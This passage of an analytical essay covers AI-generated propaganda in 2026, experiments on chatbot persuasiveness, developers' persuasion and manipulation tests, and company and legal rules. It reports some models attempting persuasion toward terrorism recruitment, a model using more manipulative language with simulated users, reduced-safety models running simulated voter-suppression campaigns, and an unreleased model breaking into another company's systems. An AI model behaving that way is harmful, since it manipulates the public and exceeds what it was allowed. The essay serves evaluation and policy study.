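Russian operators used generated video against the Democrats before the 2026 American midterm elections. According to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), fabricated clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats began to appear on X in early September. Some urged viewers to join a campaign called #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, and scores of other clips falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption and other misconduct. The operators seem to have wanted to arouse anger and contempt and to use the stars' appeal, as *Jud Süß* did more elaborately.

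The view counts don't show how far these clips spread, because the operators used many bots to inflate them. The German embassy in Paris had a similar interest in large numbers when it reported on its antisemitic exhibition. Inflated counts may help a clip by making it look popular, but they also make it harder for outsiders and the officials paying for the campaign to learn whether real people watched.

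In August 2026, pro-Kremlin channels on Telegram circulated deepfakes in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, found the clips had about 130,000 views in total in two weeks. The clips were apparently meant to spread hopelessness and weaken support for the war. According to the article, such a video can create doubt without fooling everyone, which fits Hameleers's findings. But 130,000 views is few for a country of tens of millions, and the view count doesn't measure how many viewers were Ukrainian or whether any became more willing to give up.

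Governments also publish generated video under their own names. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the White House posted AI-generated videos on social media, some of which combined footage of American airstrikes with popular short-video effects. This account comes from *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, which has its own reasons to criticise Washington. The article describes the videos as an apparent effort to underscore American military dominance, so they were presumably meant to inspire pride and excitement. It also quotes an American army veteran who told a PBS programme that the war should not look like a game. Such criticism shows that some people disliked the videos, but it doesn't measure their effect on support for the war.

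Videos like these are hard to judge by their accuracy. A celebratory edit of a real airstrike may contain no false claim, much as the German newsreels of 1940 correctly reported that Germany was winning. Tech Policy Press's *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* describes a study which found that most of the political deepfakes in a database were not meant to mislead anyone. Some mocked politicians with absurd humour, and many were meant to make a candidate look good.

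### Does attention matter more than quality?

Even if generated video is cheap and realistic, these campaigns may have needed bots because the hardest part of propaganda has always been getting people to watch, rather than making a persuasive video. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that limited attention and existing attitudes have long prevented lasting, large-scale changes of opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle. In their petition experiments, eight quite different strategies all worked fairly well, and the researchers suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all.

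*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 American elections in which researchers recommended human video creators to young adults. Some participants got only the recommendations, others got a dollar for each creator they followed, and another group could earn $20 in each of nine fortnightly quizzes about the creators' non-political content. The quiz incentives to follow progressive-minded creators made participants more politically engaged and moved their policy views to the left. Regular viewing can evidently change attitudes, but attention is hard to get, and few propagandists can afford to pay for it this way.

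Defenders of the opposite view reply that AI changes persuasion because it can hold a personal conversation and produce material in enormous quantities.

Conversation persuades people more than a message they read. In the large British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. In the American election trials, the chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters roughly four times as far as the average political advertisement tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*.

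But the total number of people persuaded also depends on how many people each format reaches. Suppose a video persuades one viewer in 200 and a conversation persuades one user in ten. To persuade 10,000 people, a campaign needs two million viewers or 100,000 conversations. If bots account for three-quarters of the two million views, the video persuades only 2,500 people. The conversation looks better on these invented figures, but a two-minute clip can reach people who are scrolling past. In the contest with human experts, by contrast, the conversations had a median length of 14 minutes and the participants were paid for their time.

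Companion apps are the most worrying case because a company that wanted to influence its users' politics would already have their attention. The experiment with Jessie shows that it could also keep users a little longer. But people who feel manipulated are more inclined to leave, so the company would risk losing income.

*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a business of "ghost creators", whose nearly identical, sensational videos attacking Democrats reached millions of viewers. Paid actors performed scripts written by AI, so the videos evidently didn't need synthetic faces or voices to reach that many people. AI made it cheaper to produce many scripts, and anyone who can post hundreds of versions has a better chance that one will spread. But the versions still compete with one another, and with everything else on the same screen, for viewers' limited time.

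Campaigns can also pay to reach an audience, as they could long before generative AI. *Manufacturing the Great Replacement* (Jones and Dsouza, 2026) documents an online advertising campaign that promoted the conspiracy theory that immigrants are deliberately being brought in to replace native populations. The campaign included short documentaries, and *Der ewige Jude* had used the documentary format to make invented figures look like research. Advertisers can show such films to people who would not have chosen to watch them, and as production gets cheaper, they have more money left for placement.

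## How persuasive capability is tested

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it could run a propaganda campaign. The developer can recruit people and measure whether the model changes their minds, or use cheaper tests that don't involve persuading anyone. The two approaches can give quite different results.

### A randomised test, step by step

The issues researchers choose can change the result a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders on ten British policy statements, and the AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points depending on the statement. The lead also fell as initial agreement rose, from 8.7 points at the lower quartile to 3.7 at the upper quartile, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move. A tester could therefore get an alarming or a reassuring number by choosing certain issues. Preregistration makes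 this harder, because researchers publish their plan before they collect the data.

Researchers then randomly assign participants to talk to the persuader or join a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with GPT-4o about a neutral topic, so their effects measure everything the persuasive conversation added. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used a control group that turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Since the cards may also persuade people, this comparison measures only what the AI adds to a static text. An AI as persuasive as the cards would score zero in the second design and perhaps several points in the first.

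Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Because they answer the same question twice, with an argument in between, they can guess what the researchers are looking for. A control group doesn't fully solve this, because only the people who heard the argument know which answer would please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that effects which last for months are hard to explain as politeness. That is a good defence of the small effect that remained in their follow-up, but it doesn't show how much of the original effect was a real change of opinion.

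Many people don't return for a follow-up. If persuaded people were more likely to return, the results would exaggerate how long the effect lasts. In this case, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, and participants returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a person. The true remaining effect is probably between 0.4 and 3.3 points.

Finally, researchers debrief the participants. Akbulut and colleagues had to explain that the model had pursued a hidden goal and that the charities, investment funds and food supplements in the study were invented. They used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Debriefing conflicts with the follow-up survey. If researchers correct false claims straight away, the survey measures the combined effect of the persuasion and the correction, but if they wait, participants may spend months believing something false.

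### From averages to an effect

Suppose 1,000 residents of the town with the railway crossing take part in a test. An AI tries to persuade 500 of them to support the barrier and chats with the other 500 about gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues for the barrier | 48 | 57 | +9 |
| AI chats about gardening | 48 | 49 | +1 |

The effect is 9 − 1, or 8 points. Its uncertainty depends on how much individuals differ and how many of them there are. If the changes have a standard deviation of 18 points in each group, then

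standard error = √(18² ÷ 500 + 18² ÷ 500) ≈ 1.14

The 95 per cent confidence interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 1.14, so the true effect probably lies between 5.8 and 10.2 points.

The rating taken before the conversation makes the estimate more precise, because people differ more in their opinions than in how far one conversation moves them. If the researchers had asked only afterwards, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 28, the interval would run from 4.5 to 11.5. They would need more than twice as many participants for the same precision.

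A second model takes the same test with another 500 residents and raises agreement by 11 points. It seems to beat the first by 2 points, but the interval around that difference runs from −0.2 to 4.2. Both models clearly persuade people, but the test can't establish which is more persuasive. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many people.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a safety test with 610 British participants, 421 in the AI condition and 189 who saw cards instead. The AI had instructions to persuade and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both outperformed the cards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near its alert threshold.

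The report gives its results as *odds ratios*. If 30 per cent of one group change sides, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If 20 per cent of another group do, the odds are 0.25, and the ratio between them is 1.7. Only people who start on the opposing side can change sides. If half of each group started there, and all 421 had talked to the same model, the interval around 1.7 would run from about 1.0 to 3.1. So even a rise from 20 to 30 per cent could be due to chance in a trial of this size.

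In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of changing sides more than doubled between the two models, but the error bars almost filled the chart. They think the newer model is probably more persuasive. The evidence favors that view but doesn't settle it, and the lack of a significant difference is not very reassuring because the test had little chance of detecting one.

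### Simulated audiences

In a simulated test, one language model tries to persuade another, which plays a listener with a given opinion and reports its belief before and after. These tests are inexpensive and involve no human participants who need debriefing. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes such an environment, built from records of people persuading one another. The environment was also used for training, and even small models became much better at persuading the simulated listeners. This is a reason for caution, since the same inexpensive setup can both test models and make them more persuasive. A model trained this way may also be learning the quirks of the simulated listener.

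*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested persuasion on AI "voters" and human ones using the same voting topics. The AI voters changed their minds more often and moved further, although the overall pattern was similar. If that holds generally, simulations with AI voters could rank models correctly while exaggerating all their effects.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) reviews attempts to predict the results of experiments at Upworthy, a website that showed different headlines to different readers and counted the clicks. In one attempt, the unadjusted output of language models recovered 39 per cent of the real effect. In another, simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting a headline. Because the errors run in both directions, no single correction factor will fix the results. A panel of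 ten simulated characters with different personalities ranked headlines worse than one generic reader did. The review also cites a study in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who decided not to buy, which may be why AI voters give in so easily.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports that simulated people also vary too little. This is a serious fault in a test of propaganda, because a test on similar, average listeners would not detect effects like those of Nazi radio, which backfired in places where antisemitism had been rare.

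Simulating the listener can change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used more manipulative language with simulated users than with real participants.

### Judging arguments and testing willingness

Testers can also have an AI judge grade the messages without using a listener, but the grades may mislead. The debaters in the Hackenburg experiments had spent years learning to impress judges, yet they were only about one point more persuasive than tournament winners from the general public. Predicting what will work is hard for AI too. In one study of Upworthy headlines, a specially trained language model picked the winner in 47 per cent of experiments, and a simpler statistical method did so in 46 per cent. An AI judge that marks down false claims would also underrate how persuasive a dishonest message is, because listeners seldom notice such claims.

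Google DeepMind uses its judge more narrowly, to detect eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and "othering and maligning" (setting an out-group apart and disparaging it). The researchers checked the judge against thousands of human annotations. In the public policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one cue when the researchers told it to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded, so counting only the cues would have made the first version seem far more dangerous than the second.

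A third kind of cheap test measures whether a model will try to persuade at all. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025) told models to persuade a simulated user on topics ranging from harmless claims to terrorist recruitment. A second model then judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Many models that always refused to help with a crime would still try to persuade someone else to commit it.

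When Kowal and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on fewer than 10 per cent of the clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro tried on almost all of them. Gemini's rate depended heavily on the settings, so a single compliance rate describes a model in only one configuration. Gemini's rate fell to 75 per cent when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, and from about 90 to about 25 per cent when they gave the model more time to reason.

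*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested a small open model without instructing it to persuade. The model did not try to persuade on clearly harmful topics, even after the researchers had adjusted its internal workings to give it an "evil" character. This is mildly reassuring about unintended persuasion but has little bearing on propagandists, who would tell the model to persuade.

These willingness tests don't measure whether an attempt at persuasion would succeed. They are still useful, because a model that reliably refuses does no harm, however persuasive it could be. But that protection is lost if someone removes the model's safeguards.

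### What the UK institute and the developers report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, relies mainly on experiments with people for its evidence on persuasion. Several of its staff ran the Hackenburg contest, in which 48 per cent of people who initially opposed the statement supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across groups of human persuaders. In June 2026 AISI also released RealityTest, which checks whether an AI discloses that it is an AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. The test is relevant to covert campaigns, but it measures disclosure rather than influence.

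Google DeepMind's study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, more than its pre-release trial. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes the study as the foundation for how it tests its models. On policy and investments, the AI changed beliefs more than the cards did. On health, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did, unless its instructions told it to manipulate. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a trial on British volunteers may be a poor guide to how a model would affect Indian voters. The study tested no earlier model, so it can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro is more persuasive than its predecessor.

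Anthropic tests whole campaigns on a simulated audience. Its *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a test in which models were told to run an operation lasting several weeks on an imitation of several social media platforms. They had to create accounts, post, track results and cope with bans. The goal of one scenario was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the goal of the other was to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotionally charged messages. Anthropic used versions of its models with reduced safety training and ran each scenario eight times at the highest difficulty.

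| Model | Voter suppression (median score out of 32) | Polarisation (median score out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the higher of Anthropic's two manipulation thresholds, but the company called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between strong models, and the targets were simulated. Anthropic is working on a more realistic test. The fully trained versions of the models refused both tasks.

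Anthropic's caution seems right, but the score is still informative because it largely measures the logistics of propaganda, which may be harder than the persuasion. The polarisation scenario also comes closer than the other tests to what Soviet and Nazi film-makers were trying to do, except that no human read the messages.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to requests for help planning violence or committing fraud. Such results don't show how persuasive a model would be if it complied with a harmful request. Some evidence on the persuasiveness of OpenAI's models comes from outside the company, in the Hackenburg contest, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 among its six models.

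These results come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI with people. The model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies, though that figure rests on only 12 estimates and is probably too high. Even so, a model's measured persuasiveness may depend partly on how it was tested.

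### What a better test would add

**Accuracy.** A test should report how many checkable claims the model made and what share were true, alongside the persuasion effect. Better still, each test should be run twice, once without restrictions and once with an instruction to use only accurate claims, with a check on whether the model complied. The difference between the two effects would show how much of the model's persuasiveness depends on making things up, as it did in the conspiracy experiments. Google DeepMind already has half of this design, because the version of its model that wasn't instructed to manipulate was also instructed not to invent misinformation. An accuracy score still wouldn't catch a model that misleads with selected true statements.

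Google DeepMind's study counts its model's use of "othering", which is among the most common cues, but doesn't measure how participants feel about the group being othered. Questions about policy can fail to detect a change in those feelings, as they failed to detect the damage that Hameleers's deepfakes did to politicians' reputations. To measure hostility, researchers could ask participants to rate their warmth towards several groups before and after the experiment, or to divide a small sum of money between members of different groups.

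**Action.** In the Google DeepMind study too, effects on belief did not always match effects on behaviour. On policy, the AI made people more willing than the cards did to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to give up part of their bonus for the cause. On investments, it led people to stake more money but did not clearly make them more likely to ask for professional advice. On health, neither kind of action differed significantly between the AI and the cards. A test that measures only one low-effort action could easily miss an effect on another.

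Most of these experiments consist of a single conversation, so they can't measure the effect of repetition. Researchers could randomly assign people to one, four or twelve conversations over three months, then wait another month before the final survey. This would also show whether people come to trust a familiar chatbot more or grow tired of it, as some German audiences tired of antisemitic films. The trial of covert persuasion lasted eight weeks, but it didn't vary the number of arguments people heard.

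*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a rare test with speech. An AI that spoke its replies persuaded people more than a control conversation did. But only 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they could read a transcript as they listened, so the experiment can't show what the voice added. A cleaner test would present the same script as text, speech and video. Developers of text-only models such as Claude need this test too, because anyone can connect such a model to a speech program.

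Whichever outcomes researchers choose, they should report them separately for people who already leaned towards the message and people who leaned against it, because an average across both groups would hide how much the message reinforced existing beliefs. Google DeepMind, for example, counts strengthened and reversed beliefs separately.

### Testing hatred without spreading it

Kowal and colleagues write that nobody can ethically test on people whether persuasion towards something like terrorism works. The same objection applies to testing a modern *Jud Süß*. Participants can consent to a risk to themselves, but the people most at risk would be members of the group the message attacks, who have not consented. Debriefing might not undo the damage, since viewers of a deepfake confession often relied on it even after accepting that it was fake.

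Researchers have to use substitutes, such as an invented out-group. Participants could read about a dispute between two fictional towns, and an AI could then try to turn them against one. Nobody would leave with a grudge against real people. But there is no history of prejudice against a fictional town, and Nazi indoctrination worked better where such a history existed.

Researchers can also measure how far an AI can reduce hostility to a real group and assume that it could increase hostility about as much. The Illinois school film screenings and the AI conspiracy experiments give this assumption some support, since both produced shifts of similar size in opposite directions. The assumption is weakest for a model that makes only true claims, because true evidence doesn't support both sides equally.

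A third option is to calibrate a simulated audience, adjusting it until its responses on mild topics match those of real people, and then show it the hateful material. But hatred may not respond to persuasion the way opinions on housing policy do, and researchers couldn't check the simulation's results without running the experiment it was meant to replace.

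## Company policies and laws on AI persuasion

The developer's own rules and the law determine whether a worrying test result has consequences. The largest developers disagree about whether persuasion is a risk that could stop a release. Lawmakers have mostly targeted deception, undisclosed use of AI, and unlabelled deepfakes.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and half restores it

In December 2023 OpenAI named persuasion as one of four risks it would track in its models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would reach the highest risk level, "critical", if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest, which no propaganda film is known to have come close to doing.

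OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the same policy, removed the category in April 2025. A tracked risk now has to meet five criteria:

- It must be plausible.
- It must be measurable.
- It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- It must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021.
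- The harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and cited its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the persuasion category: limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

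Propaganda does fit these criteria poorly. Huge numbers of people died in persecutions that Nazi and Soviet films promoted, but no one can say how many of them would have lived without the films. Changes of opinion often fade, which makes the harm look remediable, but a lynching committed before they fade cannot be undone. Mass propaganda is also much older than 2021, although machines that can argue privately with millions of people at once are recent. OpenAI's decision is defensible under these criteria, but they are better suited to weapons than to harms that build up slowly and reach their victims through other people's choices.

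In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but thought this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. He also quoted an assessment generated by OpenAI's own o3 model, which described the company's argument as coherent but unconvincing and recommended at least a "research category". OpenAI uses that label for risks that don't yet meet all five criteria but deserve study, and including persuasion there seems better than giving it no category. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), read the change as a move towards treating persuasion as a matter for regulators or usage rules.

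In May 2026 OpenAI again listed persuasion as a risk, in a document it wrote to meet legal requirements in Europe and California. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it.

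OpenAI has a point about monitoring, which can detect fifty accounts requesting similar posts on the same afternoon, while a test before release measures only how persuasive a model is. However, OpenAI can monitor only its own services, not what people do with downloaded models, such as the small Llama model that became about as persuasive as GPT-4o after training. Monitoring also shows what a customer asked for, but not whether anyone believed the result.

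OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons, neither related to persuasion: its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during testing. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still assessed Astra under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement, so the decision to drop persuasion appears to stand.

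### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. Under Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people. The change must also be likely to cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI.

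If a model reached that level, the company would have to add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would have to approve the case before the company could release the model publicly. The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because manipulation causes harm more slowly than other misuse and society can defend itself. This reasoning resembles Garden's argument that critics and parodists weaken propaganda in a free country, and it has the same limitation, since a stolen model could end up in a country without such critics and parodists.

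The threshold is also high. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower levels for some risks, to cover harm that is significant but not severe, but it did not add one for manipulation. It may also approve a release partly because similar models with weaker safeguards are already available. That makes sense for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the update overall but objected that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

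The definition of manipulation is the most awkward part. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. Its example of manipulation is an AI that uses fear to push someone into a bad decision about their health.

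The two messages about the railway crossing don't fit this contrast. The film about the father is emotional, true and relevant, while the leaflet with twenty invented figures is calm and false. The company would probably classify the leaflet as a trick that exploits people's inability to check figures. But in the conspiracy experiments, much of the persuasion came from invented evidence presented in an ordinary argumentative style, so a definition of manipulation should make such evidence central.

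The threshold also concerns only people who talk to the model. Someone who used Google's tools to make a modern *Jud Süß* and showed it to millions would be changing the beliefs of people who never interacted with the AI. King writes that the company plans to study how audio, video and images contribute to manipulation, which would fill part of this gap.

Like Google DeepMind, xAI now tests for manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

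### Anthropic's usage rules

Anthropic tests its models' capabilities, including through the simulated influence campaigns in its system card, and sets rules for what customers may do. Until September 2025, its usage policy banned all campaign and lobbying content. The company then narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters. It said the blanket rule had also prevented legitimate policy research, civic education, and political writing.

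A case that Anthropic published in April 2025 shows how a rule about conduct can catch an operation that a filter for false or hateful content would probably miss. A commercial operator was running more than 100 fake social media personas for several clients and used Claude to decide when each one should comment, like or share. The personas mostly pushed moderate political views, and none of their posts went viral. The operation stood out because one customer was pretending to be more than 100 people.

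OpenAI's limits on campaigning are broader than Anthropic's revised rule, since they can also stop a candidate from getting help with an honest leaflet. They are easier to enforce, because a reviewer doesn't have to decide what is deceptive. But a candidate can get a leaflet written elsewhere, and a propagandist who loses one account can open another with a different company, so neither company's rules can do much to reduce the total amount of propaganda.

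### The European code of practice

The manipulation category in OpenAI's governance framework matches one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

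Signatories have to assess manipulation in their most capable models and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. OpenAI probably cannot do that convincingly without a capability tier or some other measure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach their duties under the Act, so it can push for a convincing assessment.

The code's definition fits state propaganda better than either company's definition does, because it mentions beliefs as well as behaviour and large populations as well as individuals. It doesn't require the message to be false. But the code applies to developers, and it leaves open what the Commission would do about a government or party that used a well-tested model to spread hatred.

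### What the EU ban requires someone to prove

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To establish illegal manipulation, an authority has to show all of the following:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
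- Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People consequently make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Nobody has to prove that the company intended the harm. A separate clause bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

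Suppose a chatbot privately tells residents of the town that no train has ever hit anyone at the crossing, and the barrier loses the vote. The technique is deceptive, and a false safety record plainly impairs an informed decision. The third condition is harder to prove, because a randomised trial could show that the chatbot lowered support by 6 points, but not which residents it swayed. However, the law covers groups as well as individuals, and a trial is good evidence about a group. Harm is the hardest condition to prove. A later death at the crossing would count, but an authority would have to argue that the vote made it reasonably likely. If the chatbot had only helped one candidate beat another, it isn't clear that anyone would have suffered significant harm in the Act's sense, which centres on health, safety and money.

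The ban may reach hate propaganda more easily than election propaganda. It covers harm to "another person", so a chatbot that used deception to turn its users against a minority could break the law even if the users were not harmed. The victims of *Jud Süß* were in roughly the position of that minority. But it is doubtful whether the ban covers a finished film that a person made with AI and then showed to others, since the deception would come from the film-maker as much as from the AI system.

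Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, persuasion can appeal to feelings as well as reason and still be lawful, so long as it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The guidelines aren't binding, but the distinction seems right, because a stricter rule could have applied to charity appeals, funeral speeches and the newsreels of the liberated camps.

The Act doesn't apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption is serious because the worst propagandists of the twentieth century were governments, and a propaganda ministry would have an incentive to describe its work as national security.

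### Labels

From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act requires companies that offer chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that offer AI systems for generating text, images, sound or video must put machine-readable marks in the output to show that it is AI-made. People who publish deepfakes in the course of their work must disclose that AI made or altered them. They must also disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

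The Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty, but a compromise that EU lawmakers reached in May 2026 set the deadline at 2 December 2026.

The labelling rules exempt private individuals who post a deepfake for personal reasons, and obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet notice that doesn't spoil them. An AI-generated costume drama about Joseph Süß Oppenheimer would therefore carry a notice that AI had made it, but viewers could still believe a title card claiming that the story was based on historical fact. In experiments, labels and warnings left much of a message's influence intact.

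### American deepfake laws in court

Several American states have tried to ban political deepfakes rather than require labels on them, and California's attempt failed. In September 2024 the state passed AB 2839, which let people sue over materially deceptive AI content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. A second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement using an imitation of her voice, sued immediately.

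Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He held that the law restricted speech because of its content and that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections, including answering false speech with more speech. The law exempted labeled parodies, but it required text so large that the label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. Mendez also ruled against AB 2655 because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

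Minnesota's narrower law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake shortly before an election, without the depicted person's consent, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged that law too, along with a state legislator. In January 2025 a judge refused to suspend it, and an appeals court agreed. The courts reasoned that an openly labelled parody wasn't covered and that the legislator had waited too long to sue, so the case did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The judge also threw out a declaration that an expert on misinformation had filed in support of the law, because it cited articles GPT-4o had invented.

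Under American law, a false statement doesn't lose its free speech protection just because it is false. To restrict one, a state has to show that it causes a specific harm, such as fraud or defamation, and that a less restrictive rule wouldn't prevent it. This is difficult for deepfakes because they have not been consistently more damaging than the same lies in text. A legislature that bans only the video would struggle to argue that the video is uniquely dangerous. The case for such laws is stronger when a deepfake fabricates evidence of a crime or a confession, because what matters then is whether the event happened.

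### What each rule aims at

| Rule | Problem it mainly addresses | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Capability | A hateful film that one user makes and others watch |
| Anthropic's rule on deceptive political uses | Hidden identity and scale | Open hatred from a named party, under this rule at least |
| EU ban on manipulation | Deception or emotional exploitation that causes harm | Small effects on many voters |
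| EU labelling duties | Hidden machine origin | A labelled film with a false story |
| California's AB 2839, now void | False content | Genuine footage chosen to arouse hatred |

No rule in the table covers a true but hateful message very well. A chatbot could tell users every day about a real crime by a member of one minority and never mention anyone else's crimes. It could do this with 100 per cent informational accuracy, while disclosing that it is an AI, and without any unusual skill. Many European countries have laws against inciting hatred that might apply, but American law protects nearly all such speech. The companies' own rules against hateful content could stop it if they cover the selective use of facts as well as insults.

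A rule based only on emotion has the opposite fault, because it would have trouble separating *Rainbow* from *Der ewige Jude*. Both films were made to arouse hatred, but *Rainbow* was about real occupiers and *Der ewige Jude* was about an imaginary conspiracy. Separating them requires judging facts and context, and American courts don't want officials to make that kind of judgment about political speech.

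When researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it remained good at arguing against conspiracy theories but became much worse at promoting them. This result suggests that a law could avoid some of the problems described above by requiring developers to make truthfulness the default in persuasive conversations and to publish how well their models comply. The law would regulate a product rather than a citizen's opinion, although an American court might still treat the model's answers as protected speech. It would not stop a chatbot from persuading people by reporting only crimes that really happened.

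### Monopoly, censorship and repetition

Soviet and Nazi film-makers had a state monopoly, censorship of rival films and the ability to repeat their messages unanswered, advantages that most of these rules don't address. The Nazi Chamber of Film decided who could work in the industry, and the Film Law of 1934 let censors vet scripts in advance, so the regime didn't need a theory of manipulation.

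China's rules on generative AI are closer to that system than to the European rules. Since August 2023 they have required services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and services that can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. The rules also forbid false information, so a ban on falsehood can coexist with censorship when the government decides what is false.

The best argument for concentrating on rival sources is that if people can hear the other side, regulators don't have to judge each message and a government can't easily turn the rules against its opponents. History partly supports this. German radio had held back the Nazi vote, but it began to help the party once the party controlled the programmes. Hitler's speeches seem to have moved few votes while his rivals could still campaign. In the conspiracy experiment, a correction wiped out the effect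 of the AI's false claims within minutes.

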